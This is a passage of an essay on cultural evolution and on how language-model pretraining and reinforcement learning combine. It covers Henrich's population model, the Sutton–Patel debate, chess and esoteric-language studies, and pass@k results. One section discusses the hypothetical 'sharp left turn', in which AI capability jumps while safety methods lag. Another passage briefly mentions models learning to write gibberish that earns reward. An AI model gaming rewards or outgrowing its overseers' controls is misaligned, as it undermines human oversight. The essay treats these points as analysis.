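In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) explains mathematically why copying accuracy and the number of learners matter. He uses the case of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Over roughly 8,000 years, Tasmanians apparently lost several valuable technologies, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets and boomerangs. Henrich argues that too few people were left to maintain difficult skills. *Model 9*, a tutorial on his argument, gives the example of fishhooks. In a large population, some skilled makers will pass on the craft even if others forget it, but in a small one, a few failures to pass it on can end it.

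In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous one, and most fall short. The most common shortfall is α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Results vary because some learners are careless and others are lucky or have a good idea, and β measures this spread. Henrich gives the results a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail, so a learner occasionally surpasses the expert.

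The rest follows from two properties of this curve. The average result is better than the most common one by 0.577β, because of the long upper tail. And among N learners, the best should exceed the average by about β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If this generation's average skill is z, its best member has a skill of about z + β ln N. The next generation copies that person, loses α and gets back 0.577β, so its average is z + β ln N − α + 0.577β. Subtracting z gives the change from one generation to the next:

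Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Copying errors pull average skill down, while the chance of an exceptional learner pulls it up. The two balance when the population is

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is 7 times β, the population needs about 620 learners to stop the skill from declining. If α is 8 times β, it needs about 1,670. Each further increase of 1 in the ratio of α to β multiplies the required population by about 2.7, so a slightly harder skill can need a much larger society. An easy skill, with α only twice β, survives in a group of five. The same people could therefore keep improving simple tools while losing complicated ones.

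Under the formula, each extra learner also adds less than the one before. Going from a thousand learners to a million adds 6.9β to the gain in each generation, and adding another 6.9β takes a billion learners. If this model applies to AI agents, large populations that share discoveries should progress faster than small ones, but with steeply diminishing returns to adding more agents.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone can find the best practitioner and learn from her. If children learn only from their own parents, the average child copies an average person, so the term β ln N disappears. Skill then falls whenever α is more than 0.577β, however large the population is. The relevant population size is therefore the number of people whose work a learner can see and compare, which might be a few dozen in a country of thousands.

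The model doesn't fit Tasmania well unless its people were divided in a similar way. The usual estimates put the island's population at a few thousand when Europeans arrived. With 4,000 learners in one pool, the model predicts decline only for skills with α at least 8.9 times β. Nobody has measured that ratio for a fishing spear, so one can always choose a value that makes the model fit.

Data from other societies give mixed support. On ten Oceanic islands, larger populations had more tools and more complicated ones. Mark Collard and colleagues found the same pattern across 45 food-producing societies, but not across 34 hunter-gatherer societies, which are better stand-ins for early humans. *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) argues against using population size to explain changes in Stone Age technology. Climate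 and diet also affect what people need to make, so a group that gives up fishing will stop making fish spears even if everyone remembers how.

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested in the laboratory how group size affects whether people keep skills. *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* (Science News) reports that 366 male students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They saw how to draw a simple arrowhead and a harder fishing net, then tried to copy or improve the designs over 15 trials. By the end, eight of the two-player groups were drawing only arrowheads, compared with five of the four-player groups, two of the eight-player groups and one of the sixteen-player groups. There were at least 11 groups of each size, so larger groups were more likely to keep the harder skill. *United We Improve* (Yong, 2013) reports that another team independently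 reached a similar result.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the Derex data and claimed that larger groups did worse than their numbers alone would predict, since a group of sixteen has many more chances than a pair to include someone who can draw the net. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that individuals in larger groups were, if anything, slightly more likely to draw nets, though the trend was not statistically significant. He added that, in the theory, group size helps mainly by providing more chances. This is a good reply, since Henrich's theory doesn't assume that people in large populations are cleverer than people in small ones. But it also means that the experiment confirmed the least surprising part of the theory, which is that a group with more people has more chances to succeed.

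### When learning fills a lifetime

In Henrich's formula, a population above the critical size gains the same amount of skill every generation, without limit. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, objects that the more knowledge a culture accumulates, the longer each new person takes to learn it.

If someone has 40 years for learning and discovery, and existing knowledge takes 10 years to learn, 30 are left for adding to it. Once the amount of knowledge has doubled, learning it takes 20 years and leaves 20. When learning takes all 40, nobody has time to discover anything, so progress in Mesoudi's models stops at an upper limit. Growth would slow much earlier, as the time left for new work shrinks. Mesoudi also reviews studies of the history of science and technology that suggest the time needed to learn existing knowledge has already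 begun to matter.

*Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* describes a more recent model with a similar constraint. Each simulated person starts with a fixed amount of effort to use on copying or inventing, and is eventually replaced by a newcomer who knows nothing.

People have found ways to raise the limit. A good textbook lets a teenager learn in a year what took mathematicians generations to work out, and specialists can ignore most of what their society knows. But specialisation also makes it harder to connect a discovery in one field with a problem in another.

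This constraint applies only partly to machines. A developer can copy a trained network in minutes, so its successors don't each need 20 years of school, and a single network can hold knowledge that people have to divide among hundreds of specialists. Mesoudi's argument therefore gives some support to forecasts in which AI continues to advance where human researchers have slowed down, but it doesn't address whether the AI would be any good at making discoveries.

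### The case for reasoning first

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a much larger role. He argues that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", a term from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Other animals and plants defend themselves with poisons, shells and speed, which change only as fast as evolution allows. Humans can get past these defences within a lifetime by working out how things behave and devising traps, tools and ways of cooking. Pinker thinks this ability evolved together with language and cooperation, because know-how is worth more to people who can trade it. Culture still matters on this view, but mostly because reasoning produces knowledge worth passing on.

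Henrich's supporters can answer that people often follow useful procedures without understanding them. Pinker's supporters can reply that blind copying would never have produced a harpoon. Results from a computer game in which players combined tools to build virtual totem poles partly support both sides. The researchers compared people with simulated players that varied their designs at random, and found that human reasoning was critical to producing new designs. But groups that shared information built more complicated objects than any isolated person did in the same time.

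The fossil record is a problem for the strongest version of the cultural thesis. Herrmann and colleagues think that the crucial social skills had probably not evolved in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago, partly because archaeologists find few signs of elaborate cultural differences between its groups. Yet it already had a much larger brain than a chimpanzee, so something else must have made larger brains worthwhile, at least at first. Better reasoning is an obvious candidate, though simple copying of stone tools could have contributed.

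The disagreement affects what a forecaster should watch. If human intelligence comes mostly from culture, a machine with ordinary reasoning ability could become very capable by learning from what people have written, but its progress would slow as it ran out of text. If human intelligence comes mostly from individual reasoning ability, learning from text would give a machine many answers but little ability to find new ones. Progress would then depend on improving how well each system reasons, and a system that reasoned much better than people could soon go beyond what they already know.

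### Sutton and Patel on imitation

Richard Sutton thinks that culture and distinctively human reasoning are small additions to abilities that people share with other animals. In the 2025 interview, Patel suggested that children begin by imitating and later learn from experience. Sutton rejected this, saying that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use. He holds that animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trying things to see what works, and that imitation is not a basic learning process. He considers school an exception that people shouldn't base theories on, and points out that squirrels learn without it.

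Patel replied that no squirrel has gone to the moon or made a semiconductor, so anyone trying to build intelligence should ask what makes humans different. He told the seal-hunting story. Sutton accepted Henrich's account of how such skills accumulate, but called it "a small thing" on top of trial and error and prediction. He said that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

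Patel and Sutton agree that people copy their elders, but they disagree about how much of the difficulty of building intelligence lies in what comes before copying. A baby learning to speak hears the sound its mother makes, which gives it a target, but it can't see what she does with her tongue, so it has to find the right movements by trying. Patel is thinking of the target and Sutton of the movements, which is why they interpret the same child differently. Sutton's claim that psychology contains nothing like imitation goes too far, since the two-year-olds in Leipzig copied a demonstrated solution 86% of the time. But those children could already control their bodies, and their perception had evolved over several hundred million years.

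The dates partly support Sutton's sense of proportion. Evolution took nearly all the time since the first nervous systems to produce an animal that could see, move and learn as well as an ape, then only a few million more years to produce people. But as section one explained, time is a poor measure of difficulty because evolution was rarely selecting for intelligence. Machines have also acquired skills in a different order from animals. Patel points out that AI systems can solve hard mathematical problems, which almost no animal can do, but lack the continual learning that all mammals have. Sutton recognised this as Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for animals is often hard for machines, and vice versa.

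On Sutton's view, success at mathematics or conversation is little evidence of how close a machine is to general intelligence, and forecasts based on the progress of language models are too optimistic. Researchers would first have to find a method that learns throughout its life as a squirrel does, and nobody can say when they will. His view does imply that the last step, from squirrel to human, might be short. On Patel's view, a machine can acquire the cultural part of intelligence first and learn from experience afterwards. If the order doesn't matter, general intelligence is closer than Sutton's view implies.

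### How much faster is culture than evolution?

Quintin Pope (2023) tried to quantify culture's advantage in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical event in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve and the methods for keeping it safe don't improve with them. People who expect one often point out that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

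Pope's explanation begins with waste. Animals learn throughout their lives, and almost all of that knowledge disappears when they die. Only genes carry over, and they change slightly each generation. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates per person. He then supposes that culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns:

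1.2 billion × 1/10,000 ≈ 120,000

Since evolution makes one update per generation, he concludes that culture moves about 100,000 times faster.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are guesses, and the comparison treats one update to a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks the brain update is probably better, but it could easily be worse, because selection acts on a whole population and on many genes at once. If one generation of selection were worth 100,000 brain updates, culture's advantage would almost disappear.

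At Pope's rate, 20 years of culture would match two million years of evolution. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 300,000 years, or 15,000 such periods, which would match 30 billion years of evolution, more than six times the age of the Earth. For most of that time, however, people's tools changed very slowly. Evidently, people don't become more capable at the rate they store information. Much of what a culture passes on is names, stories and local gossip, and small groups lose skills as well as gain them. Cultural change has clearly been much faster than genetic change in the past few thousand years, but Pope's figure is too high for most of human prehistory, and one shouldn't use it to convert evolutionary time into computer time.

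Pope's main argument depends only on the direction of the comparison. He says humans leapt ahead because culture began to save some of the huge amount of learning that had been going to waste. AI developers don't waste effort this way, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of splitting it across millions of training runs for much smaller ones. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect a similar sudden jump in AI, since there is no wasted learning for a breakthrough to recover.

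This argument is persuasive about training, but less so about what happens afterwards. A model working on a difficult problem with a user may learn something useful that no other copy ever learns. Across millions of conversations, much of this learning is lost, as it was among animals before culture. Developers can recover some of it by training on saved transcripts, so the reserve of unshared learning is surely far smaller than the billionfold one in Pope's account of evolution. A reliable way for copies to pool what they learn could still produce a noticeable jump in capability.

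Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress and names two ways it could happen. AI systems could contribute so much to AI research that each generation speeds up the next, or they could seek out new data that gives them useful abilities, for example by running and analysing biological experiments much faster than people do. He expects both to produce smaller relative jumps than culture did and to give researchers more opportunity to experiment along the way.

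## Starting reinforcement learning from human knowledge

Developers of language models have in effect bet on Patel's order. They first train a model on the written part of human culture, then let it learn by trial and error.

### How developers train current models

Pretraining splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and adjusts the model's weights θ to maximise

Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

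Here xₜ is the token at position t, and P is the probability the model assigns to it given the tokens before it. The sum covers every token in the text, so each one provides some feedback. Developers track progress with the loss, which is the average of −log P on text the model wasn't trained on and is lower when predictions are better.

A base model is awkward to use. For example, it may follow a question with four more questions, because many questions on the internet appear in lists. Developers therefore fine-tune it, with the same training objective, on examples of the behaviour they want, including reasoning before answering. These examples may be mathematics problems followed by each step of the solution.

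Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Group relative policy optimisation, a popular algorithm, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If four of sixteen attempts pass, it makes those four more likely and the other twelve less likely. If all sixteen fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

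Some developers tried trial and error first, without success. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recalls an early OpenAI agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it almost never got a reward to learn from. Developers now train similar agents more successfully, but they start from a language model.

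### Is pretraining more like culture or evolution?

Pretraining is like cultural learning in that the learner starts from what others have already discovered. A model that has read thousands of proofs doesn't have to rediscover algebra, just as a child among seal hunters doesn't have to reinvent the harpoon. Both can then improve with practice.

But a child watches people act, asks them questions and chooses whom to copy. A model in pretraining gets a fixed set of documents, many of which leave out how the writer reached the result. The model also needs far more language than a child does. Patel puts the training data of Meta's Llama 3 at about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need over 250,000 years to finish it. A child can learn from much less partly because evolution has shaped the human brain. A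 model starts with random weights, so pretraining also has to provide some of what a child gets from evolution.

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A zebra, like the gazelle that Silver and colleagues describe, can run almost as soon as it is born. Nobody knows how to rerun the evolution that gave it this ability, but developers know how to train a network to imitate internet documents. Karpathy sees this as the practical way to give a network enough built-in knowledge and intelligence for reinforcement learning to work.

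Patel objects that pretraining gives a model knowledge, which evolution mostly doesn't do for people. Human DNA holds a few gigabytes at most, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so it must contain a method for learning during life. Karpathy replies that pretraining provides both, because as a model learns facts it also develops the ability to learn from its prompt. It can then pick up a new task from a few examples without any change to its weights. He thinks the facts may even get in the way, because models rely on them too much and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the part that solves problems, which he calls the "cognitive core".

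Karpathy also doubts that people use reinforcement learning much for thinking, as opposed to physical skills such as throwing a ball. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because he finds that he predicts people better, including himself, when he assumes they do use it for thinking. Neither supports his view with an experiment. If Karpathy is right, the last stage of training has no close human counterpart, and human intelligence is weaker evidence that this stage will lead to general intelligence.

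If Karpathy is right, AGI could come sooner, because developers already have a substitute for evolution, the slowest of the three processes, that needs much less computation. If Patel's objection holds, they have captured human knowledge but may still lack the kind of learner that evolution produced. Testing models on tasks where their stored knowledge is of little direct use should help show which view is correct.

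### What a good starting point is worth

Suppose a task requires thirty yes-or-no choices, and a program gives a reward of 1 only if all thirty are right. An agent that guesses randomly has one chance in 2³⁰, so it needs about a billion attempts on average to get one reward. If pretraining lets the agent make each choice correctly 90% of the time, its chance of success rises to 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2%, and it needs only about 24 attempts on average.

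Each reward also carries more information. If an attempt passes with probability p, the average information in the result, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, which it does when passing and failing are equally likely. A result that is almost certain to be "fail" carries almost no information, because the agent could have predicted it.

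| Chance that each choice is right | Average attempts per success | Information in one reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.07 billion | 0.00000003 bits |
| 70% | 44,000 | 0.0004 bits |
| 80% | 808 | 0.014 bits |
| 90% | 24 | 0.25 bits |
| 97.7% | 2 | 1 bit |

Going from 80% to 90% is a modest improvement in the model, but it makes success 34 times as frequent. A somewhat better base model can therefore make a hopeless task learnable through reinforcement learning. Beyond 97.7% the information falls again, to 0.19 bits at 99.9%, because success becomes predictable. Developers do best with problems the model solves about half the time, and they need harder ones as it improves.

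A worked solution is much more informative than a reward. An agent that guesses all thirty choices gains 30 bits from reading the solution, about a billion times as much as it gains from one reward. Even an agent that gets each choice right 90% of the time gains about 14 bits from the solution, against 0.25 from a reward. So it makes sense to imitate first, as long as somebody has a solution to imitate.

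Real tasks are usually easier to learn than this one, because many have more than one right answer and an agent can often practise on simpler versions. But this task involves only thirty choices, while a long piece of reasoning may run to thousands of tokens.

### Measuring the effect in chess

It is hard to measure how much pretraining helps in large language models, because a full set of training runs would cost too much and the text covers many subjects at once. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They wrote each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, and pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. The longest runs used about 52 billion tokens.

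The researchers then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles. For each puzzle, a pretrained model generated several ways the game might continue, and the researchers listed these, followed by the correct line of play. The models learned from this to consider alternatives before moving, using chess moves rather than words. In the final stage, the models were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if all their moves matched the solution and 0 otherwise, much like the reward for the agent with thirty choices.

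The researchers ran reinforcement learning on models of four sizes, with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights, starting from checkpoints that had received different amounts of pretraining. This gave them 36 combinations. Their main measure was the share of puzzles that a model solved in a single attempt. They found that, over the range they tested, this approximately followed the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

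R is the share of problems solved after reinforcement learning that uses C FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. L is the loss after pretraining, N is the number of weights and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C₀ is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the value of R when C equals C₀, and g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning computation. If g were 0.05, ten times as much computation would add five percentage points.

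Pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning very well. Ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by score. The rank correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰. The match got closer with more practice, even though practice could have reduced the effect of the starting point.

Models that had seen more human games also improved faster. The gain per tenfold increase, g, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84). Larger models improved slightly faster than smaller ones that had seen the same number of tokens, but the amount of data had a stronger effect.

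The best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew. A small budget should go almost entirely to pretraining, because reinforcement learning achieves little from a weak start, but further pretraining eventually brings smaller gains. For the 20-million-weight model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. Using the fitted formula, Shen and colleagues estimated that at larger budgets the best share would rise from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. Reinforcement learning did much less to increase the share of puzzles that a model solved at least once in sixteen attempts, and extra pretraining often did more. This result is relevant to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities.

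The researchers then tested whether the pattern holds for text. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 checkpoints. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on worked solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Again, a lower loss predicted a better final score, and checkpoints pretrained on more text improved faster. They tested only one model size, so the results provide little evidence about how to divide a budget.

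Chess is a favorable setting for such a law because it has a tiny vocabulary and answers can be checked exactly, and the models were very small by current standards. The formula also can't hold forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. The study doesn't show that a machine needs human games, since AlphaZero mastered chess without any. But AlphaZero had far more computing power, and when computing power is modest, human games save a learner a great deal of practice.

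If the same pattern holds for large language models, developers can't easily make up for weak pretraining with more reinforcement learning. To make practice more effective by a fixed amount, they would have to multiply their pretraining text by a fixed factor, so each gain would need more new text than the last. That will be hard if Silver and Sutton are right that useful human text is running out.

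### Could human text be a trap?

In the position paper *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that starting from human text makes learning easier at first but limits what a model can eventually learn. They argue that a model can predict text well by using shortcuts. From enough sums such as "5+3=8", it may learn that an equals sign follows the second number without learning to add. They suspect that pretraining on human text leaves a model in a "local minimum", where small changes make it worse even though larger ones could make it better.

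Their precedent is AlphaGo, which began with human games and lost to successors that didn't. Those programs also differed in other ways, so Han and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a 9×9 Go board. One agent learned only from reward. Others first imitated games by the top 100 players, then learned from reward with a penalty for straying too far from the play they had imitated. The reward-only agent won 66% of games against an imitator with a mild penalty and 92% against one with a stronger penalty.

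This result is better evidence against the penalty than against imitation. Han and colleagues acknowledge that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could end up playing equally well. But they argue that language models need the penalty, because otherwise they learn to write gibberish that happens to earn reward. That risk is real when another neural network scores the answers, but much smaller when a program checks a number or runs a test, and several recent training methods have dropped the penalty.

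Their experiment with a language model has a similar weakness. They asked a small model which of several vectors was at right angles to a given one. After reinforcement learning alone, it scored 93% on new questions. After fine-tuning on bare answers and then reinforcement learning, it scored 100% on the training questions but only 80% on new ones, and it had stopped reasoning step by step. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the test shows the harm of fine-tuning on answers without reasoning but provides little evidence about pretraining. In the chess study, the larger models could find a wider range of correct solutions after fine-tuning on written-out possibilities than after fine-tuning on answers alone.

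Han and colleagues propose to replace the first stage with what they call reward-based pretraining. They accept that this is infeasible in ordinary language. With a vocabulary they put at about 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token answers, and nearly all are nonsense. They would therefore start with artificial tasks, such as logic games with a handful of symbols, because ten symbols allow only ten billion answers of that length. They would then gradually make the tasks harder and the vocabulary larger. Once the network could reason, they would keep its middle layers and train new input and output layers for language. The network would store facts in a separate memory and look up a few at a time, which resembles Karpathy's cognitive core.

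They leave open which games would teach the right skills and whether those skills would carry over to language. They also admit that badly chosen games could trap a model just as text might. Their best supporting evidence is that pretraining on code seems to help models reason in ordinary language, but people wrote that code, and the models learned it by prediction.

### Tests in unfamiliar programming languages

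Han and colleagues tested current models in obscure programming languages to show that they rely too heavily on what they have read. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a tape of numbers and change them. In Befunge, the program is a grid that the computer can read in any direction. The models were given the rules and some examples, and had to do simple tasks such as printing a two-letter word. They averaged about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. OpenAI's o1, which had received extensive reinforcement learning, did far better in Brainfuck, printing about two-thirds of the words and copying text correctly 95% of the time, but it sorted a list of five items only 1% of the time. Its results are some evidence against the trap hypothesis, because o1 had also started from human text.

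*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested newer models on 80 harder problems in five obscure programming languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but none solved more than 11.2% in any of the obscure languages. Showing the models three worked examples raised their average score in those languages by only 0.8 percentage points. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, listed 684,596 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. Lack of practice clearly explains part of the gap, but so does the design of the languages, since Brainfuck is hard to write even for someone who knows Python well.

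A few months later, models solved far more of the same problems. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let models edit files and run programs without limit, with up to three submissions per problem. Across four of the languages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. The *EsoLang-Bench* website had reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems in an earlier test with tools.

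The strongest models mostly didn't write Brainfuck at all. They wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck, ran the results and corrected the Python when something went wrong. GPT-5.4's scores on the 80 Brainfuck problems show how much each kind of help contributed:

| What GPT-5.4 could use | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The language's rules and the problem | 2 |
| The same, with up to five rounds of feedback from running the code | 5 |
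| A full workspace, but it had to write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| A full workspace, and it could write programs that generate Brainfuck | 79 |

These results give both sides some support. A model trained on human text and then by reinforcement learning handled a language it had rarely seen, which is hard to explain if such training leaves models stuck with familiar patterns. But it succeeded by turning the problems into ones it already knew how to solve, and it failed on most of them when it couldn't do that. People also do this when they can, and programmers invented compilers largely to avoid writing machine code. The method requires something familiar to translate into and a quick way to check the result, and a model working in an unfamiliar area of science might have neither.

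Models differ in this ability more than tests in familiar languages show. The six models that Sharma and colleagues tested scored within 6.6 percentage points of one another on a standard software benchmark, but their scores on the obscure languages spanned 88 points. The researchers then tried to pass Opus 4.6's method on to three weaker models. Written advice hardly helped. A small library of working Python code, taken from Opus 4.6's attempts but containing no solutions, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 Brainfuck problems solved to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. The weakest of the three, Claude Haiku 4.5, still solved very few, so a model apparently needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit much from tools made by others.

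## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond what was inherited

GPT-5.4 solved nearly all of its Brainfuck problems, but mostly by writing Python, which it had learned from people. Reinforcement learning may have given it a new ability or only made it better at using what it had already read. Researchers disagree about which usually happens.

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model more reliable, pretraining limits what the finished model can do. If it also adds abilities, a machine could go beyond what people have written, much as AlphaZero surpassed human play in chess.

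### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is its single-attempt accuracy. If a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, it could already solve it in some sense, and training that raises the rate to one in two makes it more reliable.

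Suppose a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the average of this over all the problems in a test. Suppose a test has two problems, and before reinforcement learning the model solves one in 30% of attempts and the other in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

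| Attempts per problem (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 50% |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can never solve the harder problem. Reinforcement learning can easily produce this result because it maximises average reward, so a large gain on one problem outweighs a small loss on another.

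### Base models with hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion weights on six sets of mathematics problems, before and after reinforcement learning. In almost every case, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming problems and for mathematics problems with pictures. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

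Some of the base models' successes could be luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a given question right. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME questions it had solved. For five of the six questions they could judge, at least one chain of reasoning was correct. Programming problems are much harder to pass by luck, because a program has to pass every test.

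They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already available in the base model. This check covered only two AIME problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k results.

Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave nearly the same result. With each one, the trained model scored more than 40 points lower in one attempt than the base model did in 256. So even if reinforcement learning only brings out inherited ability, these methods left much of it unused. In these experiments, reinforcement learning alone also narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Training a Qwen model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, widened that range and raised its score above the base model's at every number of attempts.

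One objection is that producing a right answer once in several hundred attempts is a very weak form of ability. A program that plays random legal moves in Go could, in principle, produce AlphaGo Zero's best game, but nobody would say it knew how to play. Yue and colleagues accept that random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, but reply that their base models needed only 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. This is a fair reply for contest problems with known answers. On an open problem, someone would have to find the one correct attempt among a thousand, so a model that is right half the time is far more useful.

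### Longer practice and longer chains of steps

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, claim that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies that base models can't reach even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related report from Nvidia, describes how developers got a 1.5-billion-weight model to improve for longer. They kept a penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model, but periodically replaced that version with a newer one so the model could continue to change. The report gives gains over strong baselines of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The large gain on puzzles suggests new strategies, but greater reliability could also produce it, so these figures alone don't settle the dispute.

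*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how greater reliability could become a new ability. As with the thirty yes-or-no choices in the previous section, gains on each step multiply. On a five-step problem, raising the success rate of each step from 30% to 70% raises the chance of solving the whole problem from about 0.24% to 17%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it now sometimes solves a problem that it used to fail almost every time.

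They tested this with invented algebra, which the models couldn't have memorised from the internet. In one of the four systems, the model combines two groups of three letters. It treats A as 0, B as 1 and so on, adds the letters position by position, and starts again at A after Z, so combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 single operations, then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five operations in a row.

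After training, the models solved 22.6% of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, where solving meant succeeding at least once in eight tries. Their average success rate on the problems they solved was about 60%. Accuracy on individual steps predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. So the models had learned to solve longer problems by practising only the parts.

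Whether these abilities count as new depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. A base model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts has about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If it succeeds, Yue and colleagues would say that the base model could already solve the problem.

The distinction stops mattering with longer chains. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 70% of the time will succeed about once in 56 million attempts, so nobody will ever see it succeed. At 99% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Much valuable human work consists of long chains of familiar steps, so improving reliability per step could take a machine a long way even if people had already written down every step. This requires steps that can be separated and rewarded individually. In real research, people often don't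 know which steps are needed until somebody has found the answer.

Practice also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some of the single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen mostly kept those skills.

### A little help from a teacher

A model trained with group relative policy optimisation learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, so it gets no guidance on the problems it would need to solve to go beyond its starting point. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this with a small amount of teaching.

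The researchers sorted problems by how many attempts the student model needed. They chose ten problems that it could solve only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it couldn't solve within 256. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to these twenty, and the student learned from them. The researchers then trained the student with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the whole process three times.

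They did this with five models of 7 or 8 billion weights and tested them on two years of AIME and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the base versions had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the new training made 226 of these solvable. The models could also no longer solve 38 problems that they had solved before.

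Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the 2024 AIME, ordinary reinforcement learning cut the Llama model's pass@256 from 53.3% to 36.7%, but raised Qwen3-8B's from 23.3% to 36.7%. On two of the three tests, Qwen3-8B did better with ordinary reinforcement learning than with the curriculum. Evidently, ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

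The gain from the curriculum came from teaching and practice together, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities by itself. Combining the two is closer to how people learn, since a pupil who is stuck on a type of problem can often start solving it after seeing a few solutions. But someone has to supply those solutions, and a model at the frontier of human knowledge has no more advanced teacher to do so.

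### Why the studies disagree

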